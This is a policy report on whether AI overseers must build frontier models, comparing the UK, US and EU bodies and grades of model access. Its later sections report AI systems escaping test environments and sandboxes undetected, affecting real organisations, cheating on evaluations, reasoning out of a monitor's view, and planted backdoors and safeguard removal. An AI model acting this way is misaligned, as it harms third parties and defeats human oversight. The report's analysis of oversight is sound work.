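# Whether an AI regulator needs to build frontier models of its own to oversee developers

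## What AI overseers do and the levels of technical capacity they can have

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A few companies make these models, and several governments have set up public bodies to check the companies and what they build. An overseer here means any such body, even one that cannot give developers orders. Some overseers can fine a company, while others can test a model only if its developer agrees. All of them depend on the companies to some degree for access to the models, information about them, and often people who understand the technology.

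People disagree about how far governments should reduce that dependence. Some think an overseer needs computing power, engineers and models of its own, because otherwise it cannot tell whether a company's account of its model is right. Their opponents answer that such a body would become a state developer and that government would have too much power. Both sides tend to treat "technical capacity" as one thing, though it ranges from reading a safety report competently to running a national AI service. Much of the argument is about where in that range an overseer has to be.

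### Making and running a frontier model

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights. A computer splits text into tokens (short words or pieces of words), then uses the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for each token that might come next. It produces an answer by repeating this process many times.

Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of making a model. The weights start as random numbers. The developer feeds in a very large body of text, and after each batch a program adjusts the weights slightly so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and programming. Fine-tuning continues the same kind of adjustment on a much smaller, more selective dataset, such as examples of good answers. Developers use it to turn a text predictor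 into a useful assistant and to add safeguards, such as refusals to help with weapons.

Further fine-tuning can remove those refusals because they are stored in the weights, so it matters who holds the weights. Many leading companies keep theirs private and sell access through an interface. Developers of open-weight models publish theirs, and anyone with enough hardware can then run and alter them.

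Two rules of thumb give a sense of the costs. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per weight per token, and running a model takes roughly two. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and its developer pre-trains it on 10 trillion tokens:

- Pre-training takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations.
- Fine-tuning the finished model on 100 million tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁹, or one hundred-thousandth as much.
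- Writing an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁴, so the pre-training run equals some thirty billion answers.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million GPU hours to train V3, a model it released in December 2024 (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). A GPU is the type of chip that does most of the arithmetic in training. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, that comes to about $5.6 million. This figure leaves out staff, data and all experiments before the final run, and V3 is now two years old, so it is closer to a minimum than to a typical price.

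Running costs, by contrast, grow with use and continue for as long as the service is open. Prabhakar and colleagues cite figures showing that, in the two years to late 2024, using a model of a given ability became more than 280 times cheaper. An overseer gets limited benefit from this drop because it mostly has to test the newest models, which are usually expensive.

### Regulators, evaluators and developers

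A regulator is an overseer with legal power to set or enforce requirements. An evaluator tests models and reports what it finds, and a developer trains models. One organisation can do more than one of these jobs, and every large developer evaluates its own models. But a regulator needs a statute, while an evaluator needs skilled staff and some form of access to models, either by law or by voluntary agreement. A developer needs data and a great deal of computing power.

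A safety institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI, usually without regulatory power. The United Kingdom is the clearest example of a country with such an institute but no regulator for frontier models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) says the government set up the institute to monitor the risks but, unlike the EU, held back from regulating the development of frontier models. The paper proposes a flexible, principles-based regulator to fill the gap. An overseer can therefore have a lot of legal power and little technical capacity, or the reverse. Calling an overseer "too weak" leaves unclear which of the two it lacks. The difference matters because training a model would not help a body that lacks the power to act on what it learns.

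### Six levels of capacity

The following scale is specific to this report and has no official standing. It ranks what an overseer's own staff can do, not what the law lets them require of a company.

1. **Judging documents.** Staff read what a developer has written about a model's training, tests and safeguards, and can tell a sound account from a thin one. The EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

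2. **Testing through an interface.** Staff give the model tasks and study its answers without holding the weights. An example is a test of how much of a cyberattack a model can carry out before its maker releases it. In May 2026 the US government's testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* records.

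3. **Inspecting and fine-tuning existing models.** Staff hold the weights or have equivalent access, so they can examine the calculations inside the model and train it further. They might take an open-weight model, fine-tune it until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and then measure how much help it gives to an attacker.

4. **Training small models for research.** Staff pre-train models far below the frontier in order to answer a scientific question. They could, for instance, train two small models on the same data, plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off) in one of them, and see whether a detection method picks out the right one.

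5. **Training frontier models.** A public laboratory gathers the data, chips and engineers for a pre-training run on the scale of the leading companies, and ends up with a model that competes with theirs.

6. **Operating frontier models.** The state runs such a model as a service, say for hospitals and tax offices, or for an intelligence agency. It then needs chips permanently, along with security and support staff, and its users come to rely on it. A government body that trains frontier models for use, at levels 5 and 6, is a state developer.

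The hard part of testing a model through an interface is elicitation, which means drawing out the most the model can do so that the test does not understate its abilities. The think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress) explains that performance increasingly depends on scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions, so evaluators have to experiment to find the set-up that works best. They then comb through hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning, because they cannot tell from the score alone whether the model reached a right answer by brute force or failed only because the question was faulty.

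Levels 2 and 3 are also not sharply separated. NIST reports that developers frequently give the US centre versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. An evaluator can learn much of what it would learn by removing the safeguards itself, without needing access to the weights or the skills to train a model. But it has to trust that the developer removed them properly, because any left in place by mistake would make the model look safer than it is.

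People who use the phrase "development capacity" seldom specify whether they mean level 3, 4 or 5, which differ greatly. By the rule of thumb above, pre-training a research model with one billion weights on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, about twice as many as the fine-tuning job in the earlier example and one fifty-thousandth as many as the frontier pre-training run. Small research models are therefore much closer to fine-tuning than to frontier training in the computation they require. A frontier model is also a strategic asset from the day it is finished, whereas a small model with a planted backdoor is of little use to anyone outside the laboratory.

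The differences between levels matter to both sides of the dispute. Showing that overseers must train small models to understand backdoors supports level 4, but does not by itself support level 5. The objection that publicly built models would concentrate power in the state applies to levels 5 and 6 and barely to level 3.

Current proposals call for different levels of capacity. Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* reports that, in a debate on 19 May 2026, the Parliament's main political groups warned against dependence on foreign models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and called for investment in European solutions. If those solutions are models that rival Mythos, the groups are calling for level 5, although companies might do all the training instead of the overseer. IFP also wants more "state capacity", but by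 this it means evaluators, standards and briefings, which belong mainly at levels 2 and 3.

### Three overseers on the scale

The UK's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not a regulator. By its own account, it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it tests leading models before and after release. It gets early access to models by cooperating with the companies that develop them. Several of its senior people come from those companies, including its chief technology officer, who used to lead the governance team at OpenAI.

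The institute also has priority access to national computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion. It shares these machines with others, so their value should not be added to its budget. Access to them is not evidence that the institute could train a frontier model, since, as Prabhakar and colleagues point out, a national supercomputer differs from a private training cluster. The institute's research on alignment (whether models behave as their makers intend) and on safeguards probably puts it at levels 2 and 3, with the means to work at level 4. It lists no frontier model of its own among its activities.

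Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is a research unit within NIST, the federal standards agency, and has no regulatory power. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and took its current name in 2026. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job is to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and help industry write voluntary standards.

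CAISSI is also small. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. The report also said that CAISSI had no permanent leader and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the UK institute's funding at almost six times CAISSI's and its staff at more than three times. According to IFP, the centre also has a $10 million loan spread over two years, which brings its working budget to about $15 million and explains the smaller funding gap. The president has requested $27 million for the 2027 financial year. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes six small teams, none of which was hiring at the end of September 2026.

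CAISSI is firmly at level 2 on the scale. It has assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and could do level 3 work on that model without Z.ai's permission because anyone can examine the weights. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on their recent models list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that the US centre found. This is some evidence that the UK institute's extra money and staff make a difference, though the reports leave out anything that CAISSI passed on privately. CAISSI is no longer the only American body with a testing role. Under an executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency sets a classified threshold for cyber capabilities and decides which models meet it, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*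 (2026) explains.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only regulator of the three. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, conduct evaluations and request access to models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Commission can also interview a company's staff and bar a product from the EU market, according to ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

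Counts of staff at the European Commission's AI Office vary. Shortly before the new powers took effect, the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Stan puts the evaluation unit at 36. In July, ABC News reported 38 additional people, who would have nearly doubled the safety unit if they had all joined it. Apparently they did not, because the New York Times still counted only about 40 people in the unit in late September (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

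Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* counts well over 100 responsibilities for the office as a whole. The New York Times article also found that the office was still developing the technical expertise for enforcement. The office is therefore at level 1 for now, but it has the legal right to work at level 2 and a unit that is learning how to do so. According to EUbusiness, another of its units funds research and coordinates GenAI4EU, an initiative that encourages the development of models. The office does not train frontier models itself.

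Even the largest of these budgets is small next to the industry. Private investment in AI in the United States was $109.1 billion in 2024, according to Prabhakar and colleagues, or roughly eleven thousand times what CAISSI receives in a year. DeepSeek's V3 is a fairer comparison, though an old one, because the investment figure covers a whole sector rather than a single developer. IFP estimates that CAISSI would need up to $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks. IFP allots 8% of the cost of staff and overheads to computing, or a little under $6 million. At the $2 rental price assumed earlier, that would roughly cover one training run the size of V3 and leave almost nothing for testing other developers' models. Most of the rest would go on staff, at around $350,000 a year for each technical employee.

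## The argument that an overseer must be able to build what it oversees

Training frontier models would cost an overseer many times its present budget, so anyone who recommends it has to explain why testing other people's models is not enough. Few authors have written that explanation out in full. Pieced together from several of them, it has four premises:

1. Oversight is effective only if the overseer can check developers' safety claims for itself.
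2. Checking takes access to the models, computing power, skilled staff and knowledge of how models are made.
3. An overseer can gain or keep some of these only by training models at or near the frontier.
4. The gain outweighs the dangers of the state doing so.

If all four premises hold, the state should train frontier models to oversee developers. Premises 1 and 2 are widely supported, including by writers who think an overseer can get what it needs through disclosure and hiring. The dispute is mostly about premises 3 and 4.

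### The case for checking independently

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) made an early case for premises 1 and 2. Whittlestone and Clark argued that governments lacked information detailed and timely enough to govern AI, and should measure AI systems themselves. One of their examples was a 2019 study in which NIST tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found that accuracy differed significantly between demographic groups. They argued that doing such work in-house would produce results that fit the needs of policy, train public servants to analyse the technology, and make governments less dependent on third parties. If governments did not do this work, they predicted, companies' information advantage would grow and the private sector would fund measurement schemes that suited its commercial interests.

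They asked only for the access an ordinary customer could expect. That was enough for face recognition, which companies were already selling, but it does not extend to models still in development. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose many authors included Whittlestone and several employees of AI companies, argued that regulators need to see into development itself, through company reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers. It warned that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and that thieves can steal a model before its release. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that without such visibility, a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

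Access is of little use to people who cannot interpret what they see. Anderljung and colleagues write that eliciting a new model's capabilities is often an "art", and that outside testers need experience with the latest models, as well as time and money, to do it. They add that a regulator without enough expertise is more likely to be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the industry it regulates. They propose attracting experts into government.

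In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Wills proposes supervising AI developers much as banks are supervised. Supervisors would read internal documents, observe meetings and interview staff at all levels. They could respond with anything from informal guidance to delaying a launch. They would gain expertise through this work and learn of new capabilities that a company had not announced. Wills concedes that regulatory capture is a real risk because companies offer much higher pay and have greater expertise.

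These proposals also show that "check for itself" in premise 1 can mean either repeating a developer's test or examining the records and reasoning behind the developer's conclusion. Examining records and reasoning requires strong legal powers and good judgement, but not necessarily a computer cluster. Anderljung and colleagues would also let regulators audit through third parties. In its weakest form, then, premise 1 means only that an overseer who has to take the developer's word will miss false claims, which is hard to dispute.

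### From checking to building

In Britain, the former prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague went further, writing in *A New National Purpose* (2023) that government "cannot effectively regulate something it neither understands nor can predict". They pointed out that the government's advisers had overlooked large language models until ChatGPT made headlines. They proposed Sentinel, a national laboratory that would test advanced AI, look for ways to control it, and serve as the "brain" of a regulator. To indicate the cost, they cited Google DeepMind's former budget of about £1 billion a year. That is some fifteen times what the UK's AI Security Institute now receives.

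Even so, Blair and Hague did not clearly intend Sentinel to train frontier models. They wanted it to design models that are easier to interpret and control, which could be level 4 work. They wanted it to assess the frontier, and not to push it forward without improvements in safety. Their report supports a large public laboratory much more clearly than it supports premise 3.

Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) come closest to stating premise 3 in *The National Security Case for Public AI*. Sitaraman, a law professor, and Pascal, a former White House official, argue that companies underinvest in safety because it is a public good, so the US government should be at the cutting edge of safety research. For that, they write, the government needs its own capabilities, on which public employees and independent researchers can "build frontier models and conduct safety testing". They do not explain why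 safety research would require building frontier models rather than using existing ones. Sitaraman and Eyre (2023) had earlier proposed a US Artificial Intelligence Service to build expertise in government, a goal that does not depend on premise 3.

Sitaraman and Pascal offer more support for premise 4. If a model had alarming new abilities, they would prefer public employees to encounter it first, because the public can hold them to account. Government could keep the model in a closed, classified facility, would face less commercial pressure to release it early, and has decades of experience guarding nuclear weapons and disease samples. They concede that the US government has itself abused its power, such as by spying on civil rights leaders, and they call for strict privacy rules and independent oversight.

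The proposal has two weaknesses. It relies partly on the media for accountability, but media scrutiny is difficult in a classified facility. It would also keep private AI alongside public AI, so companies would go on training their own models. Public employees would then be the first to encounter a dangerous system only if the state were ahead of the companies. Otherwise, the state's laboratory would be one more place where something could go wrong.

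Interest in public AI has spread since then. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025) examines the efforts of nine governments, including India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. But a government can want its own AI for reasons unrelated to overseeing companies, such as better public services, so these efforts are not in themselves evidence that overseers need to build their own models.

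### Knowledge, independence and leverage

Supporters of public capacity give three reasons, often in the same paragraph: builders know where the faults are, no company can cut off a public body's access to its own model, and a body that can build models is harder to mislead. These reasons support different measures, and only some concern oversight.

The argument from knowledge is that practical experience teaches an overseer what to ask. An engineer who has seen a safeguard weaken after later fine-tuning will think to ask a developer whether it has checked for that. Blair and Hague explain that reading may not be an adequate substitute because progress in AI comes mainly from tinkering and experiment, without an overarching theory. In a forum post, *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*, staff at Blair's institute concluded that regulation and research have to go together because people are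 still discovering new capabilities in existing models.

That observation also counts against the need to build. If developers do not know everything their own models can do, making a model does not reveal all its faults. Some of what is known about a model evidently comes from experiments on the finished model, which an overseer can run at level 3.

To make the case for independence, Sitaraman and Pascal cite Starlink, the satellite internet service controlled by Elon Musk, who withheld it to prevent a Ukrainian attack. They fear that an AI contractor could likewise withhold its products over a political disagreement with the government. This is a danger to the government as a customer. A state model could take over the work if a company cut off the army or the tax office, but it would not enable an overseer to test the model of a company that had cut the overseer off.

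Building its own model would give an overseer some independence from developers, but only in a limited way. For instance, if it uses AI to sift through test transcripts, it would no longer have to rely on a tool made by a company it is examining. An open-weight model running on publicly owned computers might do that job just as well.

Leverage is similarly ambiguous. Sitaraman and Pascal expect contractors to charge less and deliver on time if they know the government could do the work in-house. That gives the government leverage as a buyer, which does not obviously make a model safer. The institute's forum post calls for a public body that can speak to OpenAI and DeepMind on the same terms, which is closer to what an overseer needs. For example, if a developer says a safeguard would take a year to add, engineers who have added one to a comparable model can judge whether that is plausible.

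A regulator's legal powers give it a different kind of leverage. The EU AI Office can fine a company without ever having trained a model. If it lacks the expertise to know when a fine is justified, it needs knowledge rather than leverage, and the question is again where an overseer can get that knowledge.

### Other ways to acquire the knowledge

Premises 1 and 2 can both be true while premise 3 is false. An overseer could have a legal right to inspect weights and training records, enough rented computing power to run its tests, and staff who recently left frontier companies. It would then have everything premise 2 lists without having trained any models. *Position* (2024), a paper on technical talent in AI governance, calls for more expertise inside governing institutions so that they can set and enforce policy. That recommendation is compatible with rejecting premise 3.

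The alternatives to building have drawbacks, several of which von Knebel describes in a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila. Sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, can lead to preferential treatment. Seconding staff raises worries about a revolving door between regulator and industry, and partnerships with companies blur a regulator's independence. These drawbacks are probably the best support for premise 3, because if relying on industry for knowledge tends to give industry influence over the regulator, the state may want a source of its own.

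But a state laboratory would also have to recruit engineers. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, considers the workforce the biggest obstacle and rejects the idea that government can recruit and keep leading experts just by paying more. If Lockwood is right, the state may be unable to build a frontier model at all. But if the state can hire people who already know how to build one, it acquires much of the knowledge before it trains a model.

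The word "keep" in premise 3 therefore matters more than "gain". Methods change quickly, and an engineer who left a company two years ago may not know how it trains models today. Regular training runs could keep an overseer's knowledge current, and might also help it retain engineers who would get bored with testing.

Premise 3 does not establish that an overseer itself must build frontier models, for two further reasons. A separate public laboratory could do the training and lend its staff to the overseer. Sitaraman and Pascal write about the federal government as a whole, not about a regulator. The phrase "at or near the frontier" also needs its own support, since for some tasks people may learn the same lessons from small models.

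### Why an own model does not replace access

A model that the state builds would have different faults from the models it oversees, because models with similar designs and amounts of training compute can still differ in their data, fine-tuning and safeguards.

Suppose a company says that its new model cannot break into a corporate network unaided, and the state has trained a model on a similar scale. If the state's model fails at the task, that is weak evidence for the company's claim, because the company may have used better training data or scaffolding. If the state's model succeeds, the overseer has good grounds to demand a closer look. In both cases, the overseer has to test the company's model to find out what it can do. Similarly, researchers can plant a backdoor in their own model to find out which detection methods work, but they cannot learn from it whether the company's model has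 one.

An overseer needs to know which unannounced models a company has, how employees use them internally, and how well the company protects them from theft. A state laboratory would not learn any of this by training its own models or studying a model's weights, but Wills's supervisors could ask the company about it.

In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, a paper about AI in diplomacy and military decisions, Pozniak and Sania (2026) also distinguish capacity from access. They want governments to invest in their own capacity and developers to provide access for outsiders, and they warn that meaningful oversight will remain theoretical without access. Under Blair and Hague's plan, Sentinel would have relied on companies to hand over the code and details of their models, voluntarily or under a legal requirement, even with a budget that could rival DeepMind's. Building models can therefore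 give an overseer knowledge, but if companies can refuse to let it examine theirs, it first needs a right of access.

### Evidence that would bear on premises 3 and 4

A controlled trial would test premise 3 most directly. Researchers could plant faults in a model and give it to two teams with the same access, time and money, one with recent experience of frontier training and the other with experience only of testing and fine-tuning. If the first team found no more faults than the second, premise 3 would lose much of its support. If it found more, the trial would be worth repeating with engineers who had trained only small models, and with former frontier engineers who had been away for several years. Those results would indicate how large a model an overseer has to train, and how soon the overseer's knowledge goes out of date.

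The existing record is much less informative because neither the UK institute nor the US centre is known to train frontier models, so comparing their findings cannot show what building adds. The history of aircraft and reactor regulation could provide indirect evidence. It would support premise 3 if regulators had missed a serious fault because only the manufacturer's engineers understood the design, and it would count against the premise if regulators had a long record of catching such faults without building aircraft or reactors themselves.

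The gain that matters for premise 4 is how much more a state-built model would improve oversight than the best other use of the same money. A laboratory that found ten extra faults a year would be a poor investment if spending the same sum on testers would have found twenty. The gain also depends on whether anyone acts on the findings, for example by delaying a release.

The dangers, above all the concentration of power in the state, are harder to measure. Past cases can still help, especially those of public bodies that have both run and overseen a technology, or both protected systems and exploited their flaws. Researchers could check whether the oversight suffered and whether courts and legislatures enforced the limits they had set. Records of thefts and leaks from state laboratories and intelligence agencies could also help test Sitaraman and Pascal's confidence that government can keep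 dangerous things secure.

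## Testing developers' models, and how access can be refused

An overseer with its own model still needs access to companies' models, and the depth of that access limits what it can learn. Who can end that access also matters. In 2026, the US government cut foreign users off from two American models, and later asked two companies to withhold new models from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

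### Six grades of access

At the shallowest level of access, a tester uses the same interface as customers, sending prompts and reading the answers. If the model writes code that breaks into a system, the tester knows it has that ability, but a failure is much less informative because the model may have refused or may have needed better tools. Rare faults are also hard to find this way. If a fault appears in one prompt out of 10,000, a tester who sends 1,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of seeing it, and a fault set off by a secret phrase could appear far less often.

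At the next level of access, testers use the same interface, but the developer disables the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Testers can then measure roughly what a criminal could do after getting past the filters. The model will still refuse any requests it was trained to refuse, unless the developer also supplies a version without those refusals.

Testing without safeguards can do harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off, and AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. Developers have had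 similar accidents. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI models with reduced safeguards got out of a test environment that OpenAI believed was isolated and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

A third grade of access adds the model's full written reasoning. Frontier models usually write out their thinking before they answer, but developers may show customers only a summary. With the full text, evaluators can see whether a model recognised a test or reached the right answer by cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capabilities. Developers' main worry about sharing the text is that a rival could use it to train an imitation.

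Models' written reasoning is also becoming less informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. According to a summary on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing any working, including ones that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six. Testers have more need to look inside models as they become able to do more without writing.

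With fine-tuning access, a tester can train the model further on the developer's servers without receiving the weights. This shows how easily someone could remove the safeguards. It can also expose a model that is deliberately underperforming. If a little training produces a very large improvement, the model probably had the ability already. The risk is that the tester creates a more dangerous version of the model, which someone then has to contain.

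A tester who has the weights can study the calculations inside the model. They can also calculate gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output, and use these to search for prompts that make the model fail, rather than guessing at them. A tester with their own copy can repeat a test a year later on exactly the same model. But that copy also gives thieves a second place to steal the whole model from. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, has said that AI companies could not prevent a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

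Training records cover the data and methods the developer used to make the model, and the results of its internal tests. A tester can use them to check whether the test questions were in the training data, which would inflate the model's score, or whether the developer knew of a fault before release. The tester cannot read this information directly from the weights. But leaked records would help a competitor build a similar model, and a tester may be unable to tell whether the records are complete.

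Casper and colleagues made an influential case for the last two grades in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They pointed out that auditors with only an interface can try a limited number of prompts, choose them based on their own assumptions, and may misjudge why the model answered as it did. This argument is strongest for rare or hidden faults and weaker for measuring how well a model can attack a network when asked, because a tester can learn a lot about that through good elicitation with the safeguards off.

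### The security cost of deeper access

The fullest recent treatment of the risks comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, distinguish three levels. At the first, evaluators see little more than a model's answers. The second adds a partial view of its internals, its raw reasoning and the ability to fine-tune it. The third covers everything, including weights and training data. Drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, they then rate how much each type of access contributes to each security risk. "High" means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access, and "low" that the access helps only indirectly. Part of their matrix looks like this, with a dash where they give no rating:

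| Type of access | Theft of the model | Reconstruction by a rival | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

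Even the ordinary interface carries some risk, since anyone who can send prompts can look for ways around the safeguards or use the answers to train a copy. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest type of access, and sending prompts and seeing evaluation results the least risky.

The ratings are expert judgements, not frequencies of actual attacks, and the paper calls them indicative. Google supported the project. The paper's scope excludes access by government regulators, so the ratings apply only loosely to a public overseer, which might guard its premises better than a small testing company but would also attract more foreign spies. Because the matrix covers only risks, it cannot show whether a given type of access is worth having.

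Many of the recommended protections let testers work with a model without taking a copy of it. The developer can keep the weights in a secure environment that blocks copying, log each session and issue passwords that expire. In principle, a tester could do almost everything there that they could do with their own copy. But the developer might be able to watch the tests, and could end them at any time. A private copy would make the tester more independent but would also increase the risk of theft.

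### Voluntary access and the EU's legal right

In Britain and the United States, developers let government institutes test unreleased models by agreement. According to Hurel and colleagues, AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Cooperation can also extend beyond the models. In July 2026, AISI described its attempts to defeat the monitors that frontier companies use internally.

A company that gives access voluntarily can choose which model to share, with whom and for how long. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, notes that several companies have given some outside evaluators access before release. Hurel and colleagues cite research showing that other companies gave outsiders almost no access to unreleased models. Companies have reasons to cooperate, such as free expert help and a better reputation, but those reasons are weakest when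 a test might delay a profitable launch.

The EU's AI Act makes access a legal duty instead of leaving it to the developer's permission. Under Article 91, the Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over the documentation the Act requires it to keep, and any other information needed to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. The developer can be fined for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

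Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if the information it has received is not enough to judge compliance. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models, especially after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations. The Commission can request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording may be broad enough to cover fine-tuning and weights, but the article mentions neither.

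Article 93 lets the Commission act on what it finds by asking a company to comply with its obligations, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company offers its own commitments in talks, the Commission can make them binding.

Companies' basic duties under these rules began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The requests for information that the AI Office sent later that month belong to the first of the three steps. Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

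Signatories to the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to internal components and versions without safeguards where appropriate. Hurel and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what counts as sufficient. A company and an evaluator can therefore both accept the code and still disagree about whether a test needs the weights.

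The EU's legal right has limits too. It applies to models that companies place on the EU market, so it would probably not cover one that a company offers only to American customers or uses only internally. It does not require the AI Office to approve each model before release. The office is also still short of technical staff who could use the access.

### How Britain lost and regained access in 2026

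The events of 2026 showed that a developer's home government can also obstruct access to a model. Until this year, the usual worry was that the developer might refuse to share it.

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including those working in the United States, could access Mythos and Fable, the company's most advanced models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the reported trigger was the discovery of a way around the models' safeguards that exposed powerful hacking abilities. Anthropic could not quickly separate users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

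A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for the more specialised model. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. Legal commentators noted that the government had never before enforced export controls against access to a running model, as opposed to shipments of chips or transfers of weights. The directive applied to foreign persons, a category that includes the staff of foreign safety institutes, though it did not single out testers.

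The second interruption did concern testing. In September, Anthropic offered its new Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations and did not give it to AISI. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, writes that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

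*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request applied to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which the two companies had launched on 22 September. If so, AISI lost the chance to find faults in these models before the public could use them. AISI could still do some work, and on 28 September it published findings on another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra.

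It is unclear how much choice the companies had. Stan describes a request, while Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing. The difference may not have mattered much, because a company that had seen the June directive had good reason to comply with a request, and no British law required it to keep sharing.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. According to Butcher, the newspaper said access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had returned after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to requests for comment.

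*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which AISI published on 2 December, provides stronger evidence from its tests of unreleased models. One was a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, 凤凰网 reports. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment meant to confine them, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which a model refused, which were 64% of all Mythos 5.2 runs.

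AISI had therefore regained deep access to at least one developer's newest model within weeks. But Britain may no longer get models as early as the Americans do, since the US government could still test each one first. The White House could also make the same request again.

### What a British-built model would have changed

A British frontier model would not have let AISI test Mythos 5.1. It might have helped AISI guess better what to look for once access returned, but a delay of a few weeks leaves little time to use those guesses.

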